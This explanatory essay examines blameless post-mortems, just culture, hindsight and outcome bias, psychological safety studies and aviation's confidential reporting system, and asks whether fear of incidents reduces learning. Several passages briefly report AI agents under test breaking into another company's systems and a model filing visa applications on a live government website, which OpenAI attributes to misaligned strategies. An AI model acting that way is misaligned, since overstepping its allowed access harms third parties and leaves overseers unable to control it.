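# Blameless post-mortems and whether anxiety about incidents reduces what organisations learn

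## What a blameless post-mortem is, and the argument over it

A blameless post-mortem is a written review of an accident or other failure, and nobody may use the review to punish the people involved. After a failure, an organisation can try to learn from it by asking everyone involved for a full account and promising not to hold that account against them, or it can look for those responsible and punish them. People in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and software have long disagreed about which response makes the next accident less likely.

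In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House then told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). That instruction makes it urgent to know whether people disclose more when they expect punishment or when they do not.

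A post-mortem is a written review of an incident or near miss, covering what happened, why, and what will change. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or escaped the limits set for it, such as a delivery van rolling down a slope into a pedestrian because the driver forgot the handbrake. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the van rolls a metre and stops against the kerb. A blameless post-mortem assumes the driver acted reasonably on what the driver knew, and the firm may not use it as grounds for a warning or dismissal. The reviewers would ask how many stops the driver had to make that hour, whether the van sounds an alarm when someone leaves it with the brake off, and how many other drivers have done the same thing without reporting it.

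The driver may fear losing the job, and the firm may fear a lawsuit. Both are examples of anxiety about incidents, which is not a technical term and here means a person's or an organisation's fear of what will follow if an incident becomes known. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to others who can impose consequences, and it can coexist with blameless review. For example, the firm might have to explain the incident to a regulator and pay a fine, while the driver only has to tell the firm the truth.

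### From the person to the system

The blameless approach rests on a change in how safety researchers explain mistakes. Sidney Dekker, in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, traces this change to Paul Fitts and a colleague named Jones, who studied pilots' errors just after the Second World War. Pilots confused the flap and landing gear handles because the two looked and felt alike and were in the same place. They mixed up the throttle and propeller controls because the positions changed from one cockpit to the next. Fitts and Jones treated the label "pilot error" as a reason to investigate further, and they found design problems that engineers could fix.

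The psychologist James Reason gave this idea its best-known form in *Human error* (2000), written for doctors. His "person approach" explains an accident by the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of whoever was nearest to it, such as a nurse, surgeon or pilot. Its remedies are posters that appeal to fear, more written procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of litigation. Under the "system approach", investigators assume that people will make errors even in the best organisations, and ask why the defences against those errors failed.

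Reason pictures the defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Between the van and the pedestrian, the slices are the driver's habits, an alarm and perhaps a rule about parking on hills. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and harm follows only when holes in every slice momentarily line up. Active failures and latent conditions create the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as forgetting the brake, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and senior managers built in, often years earlier, such as too few staff, an unworkable schedule or an alarm that people have learned to ignore. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which can be swatted one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. Active failures are hard to foresee in detail, but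 an organisation can find and remove latent conditions before anyone gets hurt.

Reason accepts that people sometimes act wrongly. He writes that the operators at Chernobyl "wrongly violated plant procedures" and switched off one safety system after another. His claim is about how often this happens. In aviation maintenance, he reports, some 90% of quality lapses "were judged as blameless". He takes that figure from a 1997 article on discipline, and it depends on the standard of whoever did the judging as well as on the mechanics' conduct. Few of those lapses can have ended in disaster, so the figure doesn't settle how much blame people deserve for the rare accidents that kill. The Swiss cheese model is also more a picture than a theory, because it gives an investigator no way to count the layers or predict which holes will line up.

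Dekker goes further than Reason. He contrasts an old view of human error, in which systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the threat, with a new view, in which error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, where people have to reconcile safety with speed and cost. A summary of *The 'new view' of human error* credits Dekker with coining the term, though Dekker's paper attributes the contrast to earlier writers, including Reason. The new view rests on a principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what is reasonable given their tools, goals, knowledge and limited resources.

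Dekker's main example is ValuJet flight 592, which crashed after taking off from Miami because oxygen generators in its cargo hold had caught fire. Prosecutors charged employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, who had sent the generators off without safety caps. An editor at *Aviation Week and Space Technology* approved of the charges, arguing that "there has to be some fear" of prosecution for not doing one's job. Dekker replies with a description of the hangar, much of it taken from the journalist William Langewiesche. Seventy-two workers had logged 910 hours on the generators. The work card required a cap on any unit that was not "expended", while the units they were removing were "expired", and many of the mechanics were Spanish speakers working in technical English. There were also no caps available in Miami.

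Dekker concludes from cases like this that punishing and learning are "mutually exclusive". The ValuJet story supports the narrower claim that prosecuting mechanics would not have put caps on the shelf. Reason does not accept the stronger claim. He holds that people will report errors only where they agree on the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. A policy based on this idea, known as a just culture, protects honest errors but leaves some room to punish reckless or deliberate wrongdoing.

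### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who reviews an incident knows how it ended, which the people involved did not know at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of events with several possible endings, told some of them which ending had occurred, and asked how likely each had been. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced their ratings. Fischhoff argued that this unawareness can seriously limit a person's ability to learn from the past.

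Hindsight bias probably exists, but its size seems to depend heavily on the task. Safety writers often treat it as large and settled. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, for example, calls it robust and cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it. But Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of only .17, so knowing the outcome accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's judgements. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. The first, in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, well above the 1991 average. The two later attempts failed.

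A related bias, outcome bias, matters more for blame. It is the tendency to judge an act more harshly because it turned out badly, as when people condemn the driver whose van hit someone but not the one whose van stayed put. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested for it in 212 people (members of the public, healthcare staff and 41 patient safety specialists). Each read about three invented hospital incidents (a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose), along with the findings of an investigation. The researchers kept the events and findings the same but varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died.

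When the patient died, participants rated the staff as more responsible, at 3.25 on a five-point scale against 2.99 when there was little or no harm. They also chose more punitive recommendations, 67 against 42. Specialists blamed staff less overall, but the outcome affected their judgement too, with 10 of the 41 choosing a punitive recommendation after a death and 6 after a harmless outcome. These shifts are small, and people answering an online questionnaire may not judge staff as investigators would in a real inquiry. The importance that participants placed on investigating rose from 4.09 to 4.73, more than twice the rise in blame. So a bad outcome makes people judge staff less fairly but also makes them more willing to investigate. People judge staff more fairly after a near miss, but they think investigating it is less important, even though it may have the same causes.

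People who read about someone else's accident can also avoid learning from it by fixing on some way in which those involved were unlike them. *Flipping the bozo bit on flips the learning off* (2026), a blog post about an AI-related database failure at a company named PocketOS, calls this distancing through differencing, and warns against the reaction "they should have known not to do X". The post also asks how anyone can blame a person for not knowing something. One answer is that some people have a duty to find out. A fleet manager who has never asked whether the alarm works has less excuse for not knowing that it is broken than a driver does.

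### Organisations that rarely fail, and accidents that nobody prevents

If conditions matter more than individuals, some organisations should have better conditions than others. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley looked for organisations that did. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a moving deck under severe time pressure. They set out to test the prevailing view that most organisations of this kind will sooner or later "fail spectacularly". Researchers came to call an organisation high-reliability if it runs a hazardous operation for long periods with very few serious accidents. They also applied the term to air traffic control and some nuclear plants.

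The organisational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later tried to identify the habits such places share. The Academy of Management gives the usual list of five. People in these organisations pay close attention to day-to-day operations, distrust simple explanations and prepare to recover from surprises. They also have a preoccupation with failure, and they defer to expertise, which means that in an emergency, whoever on the spot knows most takes control, whatever their rank.

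Preoccupation with failure complicates any simple claim that worry is bad for learning. Reason says these organisations expect to make errors, rehearse familiar disasters and try to imagine new ones, and he observes that individuals find it hard to stay "chronically uneasy" without a culture that reminds them. That unease is fear of the hazard, whereas anxiety about incidents, as defined above, is fear of what happens to oneself or one's employer when the incident becomes known. A deck crew can dread a crash and still report a loose bolt without hesitation. The argument for blameless review depends only on the claim that fear of the consequences of disclosure does damage.

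It is unclear how much anyone can infer from the carriers. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original research looked at subunits such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation. The researchers also chose cases with good records, so they could not tell whether less successful organisations had the same habits. A clean record can also be luck, since an operation with a 2% chance of catastrophe each year has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one.

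In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, several small failures will eventually combine into a large one, however careful the staff. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody has foreseen, and tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly that there is no time to recover. Perrow's model case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a minor fault grew into a crisis while the operators misunderstood what was happening. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add more parts that can interact.

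Perrow's argument weakens the case for blame because it describes accidents with no culprit. It also weakens the hope that post-mortems will prevent the next accident, which may come from a combination of failures that no past review covered. The lesson of an incident might then be that the system should be simpler or slower, or should not run at all. But Perrow later reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, so an investigation has to establish that everyone did before the argument can be used to excuse anyone.

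### The case for dispassion

The argument for blameless review runs as follows.

1. Most failures owe more to the conditions in which people work than to bad people.
2. Those closest to an incident know facts that others lack, and they choose whether to tell.
3. Fear of punishment makes them tell less, and makes them think less well about what happened.
4. An organisation can correct only the conditions it knows about.
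5. So fear of punishment reduces what the organisation learns.

Reason and Dekker support the claim about conditions, with the reservations already given. The claim also implies that the organisation loses little by not punishing people, because most of those it would have punished could not have prevented the accident.

The driver whose van stopped against the kerb could choose whether to tell anyone, because nobody else saw it. Insiders have less choice when outsiders can detect the event. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had breached, as well as from the developers themselves. But an outsider who discovers a break-in may still not know what the developer's staff had noticed in the weeks before, or why they let the work continue.

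The argument's most vulnerable claim is that fear makes people disclose less and think less well. This is an empirical claim, but Dekker mostly asserts it ("fear doesn't work") on the authority of earlier writers. If it is false, or true only of severe punishments, the conclusion is weaker.

### The case for consequences

The opposing argument concerns what happens after the facts are in.

1. Removing a dangerous condition costs money or time, and the people who could order it are often not the people it would protect.
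2. If incidents cost those people nothing, they have little reason to act, however good the post-mortem.
3. Anger directs attention to a harm, and it expresses to the victims that someone wronged them and owes them something.
4. A promise of blamelessness that extends to the powerful lets them describe their own decisions as properties of the system.
5. So taking away blame can leave an organisation better informed and no safer, and can wrong the victims as well.

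The hospital experiment gives some support to the point about attention, since participants cared more about investigating when a patient had died. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reported after the Hugging Face break-in that some security experts had expected policymakers to act on AI only after a real incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI", had created enough public pressure. A blameless review may produce an excellent list of repairs and still leave the pedestrian's family without an apology. What victims are owed is a moral question, which findings about reporting rates can't settle.

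In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining an incident by the model's behaviour can also shield managers. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Nguyen and colleagues object that managers set the goals and the safeguards, and that an inquiry which starts from the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". They want investigators to begin by asking who decided what.

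According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended aviation's way of learning from accidents and named the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board as models. "Some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," he said. He may well be right, but he has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it does not show that any particular accident was unavoidable. One of his models, the Federal Aviation Administration, is also a regulator that can penalise airlines.

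The two arguments are compatible, because one is about what an organisation finds out and the other is about what it does next. In an invented example, staff notice 100 hazards in a year. With no threat of penalties, they report 80 and managers fix a quarter of those, which makes 20 repairs. Under threat, staff report only 40, but nervous managers fix 60% of them, which makes 24. If the managers fix only 40%, the total drops to 16. Someone could therefore accept that fear silences staff and still favour penalties, or accept that penalties push managers to act and still oppose them. The choice depends on how much penalties reduce reporting and how much they raise the share of reported hazards that get fixed, and neither argument gives those figures.

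### Staff, managers and firms

Much of the argument comes from treating three decisions as one: whether to punish front-line staff, whether to punish managers, and whether to punish the firm.

The case for a dispassionate response is strongest for front-line staff, who know facts that nobody else knows and control few of the conditions that Reason calls latent. If the firm punishes the driver, it loses its best witness and leaves the schedule unchanged. Even here, protection need not cover a driver who was drunk, and the firm needs separate tests to distinguish honest error from culpable conduct.

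The balance between blaming individuals and blaming the system shifts for managers, because they set the schedules and decide whether to repair the alarm. Each side of the argument accuses the other of protecting managers. Reason remarks that blaming individuals suits managers because it separates a worker's unsafe act from any institutional responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues fear that blaming the system, or the model, also protects managers. Both can be right, since a manager can escape responsibility whether a worker is blamed or nobody is.

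Dekker resists shifting blame to managers. Some schemes for classifying errors fault supervisors for not having spotted a dangerous pilot in time, and Dekker regards this as the old view applied, with hindsight, to someone more senior. Supervisors also act on what they know and under pressure from above. Reason likewise allows that a decision can create a latent condition without having been a mistake. This is a fair warning against assuming guilt by rank, but it is less persuasive when a manager received a clear warning and set it aside. Managers, unlike drivers, can also punish the people who warn them. Nguyen and colleagues find it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

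A firm has no feelings to hurt, and a court can fine it without singling out an employee, so penalties on the firm seem to allow both candour and consequences. For example, a delivery company pays an injured pedestrian, while the driver keeps the job and gives a full account. But executives and lawyers act for the firm, and they know that a frank post-mortem may become evidence against it. If they expect the fine to grow with what the document contains, they have a reason to leave things out, even when the driver has nothing to fear. Much therefore depends on whether the firm is penalised for the incident or for concealing it.

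## How fear changes what people report and what they notice

It matters as much to a single worker as to a firm whether the penalty is for having an incident or for hiding it. A simple calculation shows why, using the earlier example of the driver whose van stopped against the kerb with nobody watching.

### When silence pays

Let s be the penalty for a near miss that the driver reports, and b whatever the driver gains by reporting it, such as a repaired alarm or a clear conscience. If the driver keeps quiet, there is a chance q that the firm finds out anyway, and it then imposes a larger penalty, S, for concealment. Reporting is worth b − s to the driver, and silence is worth −qS on average. A driver who weighs the two reports only if

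s < b + qS

With b = 1, q = 0.1 and S = 20, in arbitrary units, the right-hand side is 3. A penalty of 5 exceeds that threshold, so the firm's own disciplinary policy keeps the driver from reporting. The firm could get the report by cutting the penalty to 2, which is roughly what aviation does when it protects pilots who report in confidence. It could also keep the penalty at 5 and raise q to 0.3, perhaps with a sensor that records whenever the van moves with nobody in it. The threshold would then rise to 7, and the driver would report.

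So immunity and detection both get people to report, but the reports may differ. A driver who confesses only because the sensor would have revealed the error anyway has no reason to add anything about the schedule.

Suppose the firm gets tougher on accidents in general and adds 1 to the penalty for every rolling van, whether the driver owns up or gets caught. The left-hand side of the inequality rises by 1, but the right-hand side rises only by q, which is 0.1 here. General toughness therefore pushes people towards silence unless discovery is certain, while a penalty for concealment alone pushes them towards reporting. When the van has hit someone, q is close to 1 and the threshold is about 21, so the driver will report despite almost any penalty. Fear should therefore reduce reporting most for events that nobody else would have noticed, which include most of the near misses an organisation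 could learn from with little harm done.

Real drivers don't know q or S, so they act on what they believe about both. They may also see no point in reporting. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) reviews the psychology of failure and mentions that teachers share their successes but keep their failures private, even when sharing is anonymous. Nobody can punish an anonymous teacher, so some of that silence must come from a low b (or from embarrassment, which anonymity doesn't fully remove). Immunity would do little to encourage a driver who expects the report to be ignored.

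### Better-led wards, more recorded errors

The best-known evidence on silence about errors came from an unexpected result. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, 55% of those who received her survey, rated their unit and its nurse manager.

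Error rates differed about tenfold between units, from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the better-rated units had higher rates. The error rate correlated at .74 with the nurse manager's coaching and at .76 with how well members thought their unit performed, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

Edmondson's explanation is that a recorded error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that good managers had made people more willing to report. She had some evidence for this. When she looked only at errors known from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was .79, compared with .31 for errors that investigators also found by chart review. The inequality predicts roughly this difference, because a mistake that is visible in the chart has a high q, so the manager's temper matters less. Drug reactions that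 involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership, which makes it less likely that the well-led units had more fragile patients. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking came close to the order of the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place.

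With only eight units, however, a correlation of .74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to .95, and the gap between .79 and .31 could be chance. The survey items closest to Edmondson's claim gave weaker results than the general ones. Willingness to report correlated .55 with the error rate, and the item on whether the unit holds mistakes against people correlated .44. Neither correlation passed her test of significance. She accepts that actual errors are "confounded inextricably with detected errors". The open units may have made fewer mistakes than the others, the same number, or more.

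The study still gives a good reason not to judge safety by counting reports. In an invented example, a ward makes 20 drug errors a month and reports 4. A new manager stops humiliating people, staff report 12, and the pharmacy uses those reports to relabel two drugs that look alike. Errors fall to 15. Reports have tripled while errors have fallen by a quarter, but a hospital board that looked only at the reports would conclude that the new manager had made the ward much less safe. If the board then rewarded wards for low numbers, it would give every ward a reason to report less. A rise in reports can also mean that errors have risen. The board can only tell the difference with a second count that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak, such as a regular check of a sample of charts.

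Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences she saw were "not an 'organizational culture' effect" and belonged to small work groups of about four to 20 people. In the punitive units, the nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake felt like "a two-year-old who had been bad". If Edmondson is right, a hospital can adopt a blameless policy and still see almost no change in reporting on a ward whose manager ignores it.

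### Psychological safety

Three years later, Edmondson named the idea team psychological safety, a shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team do not expect others to embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. She asked how safe they felt and how often their team engaged in learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. The two measures had a correlation of .80.

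The same people answered both sets of questions, so anyone who was generally happy with their team could have given it high scores on both. Edmondson therefore also asked managers who received each team's work to rate that team's learning. With these ratings the correlation fell to .60, so psychological safety accounted for about 36% of the variation in how the managers rated teams. This evidence is better but still has problems. The managers' ratings of learning correlated at .81 with their ratings of performance, and they may have credited successful teams with good habits they had never seen. No one in the study counted incident reports, and a furniture designer who admits a mistake mostly risks embarrassment, while a nurse or a pilot may fear losing a licence.

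In the same paper, Edmondson quotes a nurse from the hospital study who said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were so toxic, and so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in another unit of the same hospital feared disclosure, saying that people who made mistakes got "put on trial".

Later evidence is less clear. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies that compared psychological safety with recorded outcomes or observable conduct, excluding those that relied on staff's own impressions of safety. They screened 573 titles and kept nine studies. Five showed a significant relationship, but not all in the same direction, and the reviewers could draw no clear conclusion. In one study of radiation oncology, physicians felt safer than the other professions but were less likely to use the reporting system,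 possibly because they had little to gain from reporting even if they had little to fear.

Two of the nine studies linked higher psychological safety to fewer reported errors, the reverse of what Edmondson saw in 1996. One of them has the advantage of measuring psychological safety before errors. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*, the researchers surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and looked at their errors six months later. They counted treatment errors that had harmed a patient, whereas Edmondson also counted errors that could have done harm but did not. That difference might reconcile the two results. Harmful errors are hard to hide, so their count mostly reflects how many occurred, while the number of harmless errors counted depends mostly on how willing staff are to report them.

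Another of the nine studies fits this explanation less well. Researchers gave radiation staff five versions of a story about a patient with a pacemaker, in which the patient came progressively closer to harm. Psychological safety made staff more likely to report a near miss, and the effect was stronger in the versions where harm was closer. With the mildest versions, staff may not have seen anything to report, in which case fear wouldn't explain their silence.

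*Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses* (2026) found that nurses who felt psychologically safer reported more events, as most people in the field would expect. The standardised coefficient was 0.433 after adjusting for experience and length of service. Hata, Nitta and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *The relationship between psychological safety, patient safety culture, and work engagement*. They compared 98 departments of a Japanese university hospital, using survey answers from 1,500 staff and 6,685 incident reports from 2018 to 2020, excluding near misses. Of everything they measured, psychological safety had the strongest link to fewer incidents, with a coefficient of −0.67, and they recommend increasing it as an effective way to reduce harm.

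Their figures don't fully support the recommendation. The −0.67 compares departments with equal scores on 13 other measures, including teamwork, staffing and what supervisors expect. But psychologically safer departments also scored higher on those measures, and higher scores on several of them were associated with more incidents. Multiplying the published coefficients along each indirect path and adding the products gives about +0.66, which almost exactly cancels the direct link. By this calculation, the departments where staff felt safest recorded about as many incidents per head as the others.

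Hata and colleagues also dropped the psychological safety question closest to blame, which asked whether the team holds mistakes against people, because the answers did not fit the rest of the scale. A separate score for non-punitive responses to error had no clear link to incidents either way. The survey took place after the incidents it was meant to explain, so a bad run of incidents could have worsened a department's mood.

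Fear probably suppresses the reporting of hidden events. The inequality explains why it would, nurses describe it happening, and Edmondson's split between reported and charted errors also supports it. But none of these researchers assigned wards at random to gentle or punitive managers, and perhaps no hospital would let them. Nor do these studies show how many reports a given penalty prevents.

### Thinking under threat

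Even when people report everything, fear might also reduce learning by making them worse at working out what happened. The usual theory is threat rigidity. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that individuals, groups and organisations react to a threat in similar ways. They take in less information through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer, more senior people. Both changes push them towards the response they know best. For example, after one of its vans hit a pedestrian, a rigid delivery firm would stop consulting its drivers, send every decision to head office, and reissue its existing handbrake instructions.

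Staw and colleagues built the theory from earlier research, such as experiments on stress, and collected no new data. More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and Mazzei, 2025) still lists as open problems which threats make people rigid and under what conditions. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* points out that sticking to a learned response can be effective, but causes trouble when threats are large, new and unforeseen. A deck crew rehearses for fires so that its members will do the familiar thing when they are frightened. Someone reviewing an incident needs to question the familiar response, because it has usually just failed.

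The theory also supports the case for blameless review only in part, because it covers threats of every kind and a promise not to punish removes only one of them. A fire, for example, can narrow attention as much as a disciplinary hearing can.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach tested a milder threat, that of being wrong, in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), which reports five studies with 1,674 participants. In one version of the task, people guessed which of two symbols from an invented script stood for an animal, and the experimenters told them whether they were right. Because there were only two options, either kind of feedback revealed the correct symbol. Later the participants had to say which of the same two symbols stood for a non-living object. Those who had guessed wrong did worse, and they often could not remember their first answer. When they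 watched other people's attempts, though, participants learned as much from failures as from successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure threatens people's self-image, and that they stop paying attention.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* identifies a flaw in the task that weakens this result as an argument for circulating post-mortems, whose readers are mostly learning from somebody else's failure. Someone who learns nothing from the feedback may just stay consistent with their first guess, which produces a correct answer if that guess was right and an incorrect one if it was wrong. If 40% of each group learn the answer and 80% of the rest stay consistent, the group that guessed right will score 88% and the group that guessed wrong 52%, although both learned equally well. The commentary includes an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving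 participants any feedback.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argued in *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures”* that consistency can explain the results of some such tasks but not of their original one. Fishbach has since conceded that people in this kind of experiment tend both to stick with their first intuition and to tune out threatening news. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people, and the disadvantage of failure appeared again in the three that varied the wording of the feedback. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't show how much of the disadvantage is due to hurt feelings, because experiments that reuse a task share its flaws.

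Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with emotion. Fishbach describes a game with three closed boxes, which contain a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can ask where the small gain is or where the loss is. Players who learn where the loss is can avoid it and win 50 cents on average. Those who learn where the small gain is, and choose between the other two boxes, average only 30. About a third of players still ask for the small gain. They haven't failed at anything yet and have nobody to fear, but they undervalue information about what to avoid.

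Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated*, found two ways to reduce the disadvantage. One was to show people the correct solution instead of leaving them to infer it, which a decent post-mortem does anyway. The other was to present the same payments as losses for wrong answers instead of gains for right ones. The prospect of a loss seems to have helped people attend to their mistakes, which suggests that consequences don't always distract them. The stakes were much smaller than losing a job or a licence, so the result may not apply to heavier penalties.

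The strongest experimental evidence that people learn well when errors carry no disgrace comes from research on training. In error management training, instructors encourage trainees to explore and make mistakes rather than steering them away from mistakes, as conventional training does. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.56 on tests after the training had ended, and 0.80 on tasks that differed in structure from the ones people had practised, which puts the average trainee ahead of about 79% of the comparison group. The gain was largest on unfamiliar tasks, where threat rigidity should do the most harm.

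Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues, in *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, tried to isolate the role of emotion in learning from errors. They randomly assigned 87 people to three ways of learning a computer program. One group could make errors and received rules of thumb meant to make errors less upsetting, another could make errors but didn't receive the rules, and a third had training that prevented errors. The group with the rules did best, which suggests that the reassurance helped beyond simply being allowed to make errors.

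These are proper experiments, and they show that people can learn more when told that errors are welcome. But the errors had little consequence and were partly invited, and most trainees would never have to explain one to a bereaved family. Nobody in the comparison groups feared dismissal. Applying results from a software course to an accident inquiry is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

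### When the organisation is afraid

Nearly all of this research concerns individuals, wards and teams, but a company may fear scandal even when its employees don't fear reporting incidents internally. The inequality can describe a company if s stands for the fines, lawsuits and lost customers that would follow disclosure. Suppose s is 50, b is 5, q is 0.2 and the penalty for concealment is 100. The threshold is then 25, so the firm stays silent. Its engineers may meanwhile face no penalty for telling their managers, so they would score very well on a psychological safety survey and fill the internal log with incidents the public never hears about.

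Open reporting inside the firm might still change the decision. A leak is more likely once fifty people have read the log. If q rises to 0.5, the threshold rises to 55 and the firm discloses. But a nervous executive could respond to the same risk by telling people to stop writing things down. The studies of wards and teams don't show which response is more common.

The most detailed study of a frightened organisation is *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan. It examines accidents and near misses with the US military's nuclear weapons during the Cold War that could have led to a detonation or an accidental war. Sagan worked from US national security archives, so he could compare what had happened with how the organisations had interpreted it. He found that "incomprehension, political maneuvering, and even cover-ups" had limited what anyone learned. High-reliability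 researchers held that backup systems, strict discipline and learning by trial and error produce safety, but he argued that these had not made the arsenal safe.

It is hard to imagine a hazard more worth worrying about, so dread of the hazard evidently doesn't guarantee candour. The inequality predicts cover-ups where the penalty for a reported failure is high and secrecy keeps q low. Strict discipline may have made this worse by raising the penalty for owning up, though this is an inference. But officers who did not understand how close an event had come to disaster could not have reported it properly even if promised immunity.

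For years the United States kept armed bombers in the air. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, crews crashed planes and dropped bombs by mistake during that period. Those accidents did not stop the flights. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and contaminated the area around it, an accident that nobody could hide. The United States ended the airborne alert the next day, though the timing doesn't prove that the crash was the only reason.

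Sagan puts less weight on fear than a summary of the cover-ups might suggest. In a passage from his conclusion that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the problems "were not the product of incompetent organizations" and reflect "the inherent limits of organizational safety". The military had to keep weapons ready for use at any moment and ensure that none ever went off by accident, and he thinks it did better than anyone should have expected. His evidence has an unavoidable gap because archives contain only what people wrote down and kept, so he could find only the cover-ups that eventually failed.

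## Confidential reporting with protection from penalty

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. United had recently started collecting anonymous reports, and the crew told the airline that the charted approach was ambiguous. United warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, but no system existed for warning the pilots of other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 misunderstood the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

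The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s accident report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet before they reached the part of the approach where that minimum altitude applied. The NTSB also found that the FAA had not responded to long-standing concerns about the responsibilities of pilots and controllers once a flight was cleared for an approach.

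NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) presents the crash as the origin of the confidential reporting system that NASA, the US space agency, runs for aviation. Fear of punishment had not silenced the United crew, whose warning reached the regulator, the FAA, but went no further. Connell, a former director of NASA's system, told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the FAA "said it didn't know what to do with the information". Fear of punishment became the main obstacle only when the FAA started asking for reports.

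### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA opened a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and promised a limited waiver of disciplinary action to those who used it. According to AOPA, the programme had received no reports after six months. It may have received a few, since Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over.

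Pilots had reasons to distrust the FAA. From 1968 to 1971 it had run a scheme that offered immunity for reporting near collisions. It withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the scheme. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had helped collect. The pilots' union told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself, and suggested NASA.

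NASA had no power to discipline anyone, and researchers at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flying. Under an agreement of August 1975, the FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and grants the immunity, while NASA receives, anonymises and analyses the reports. The ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early review.

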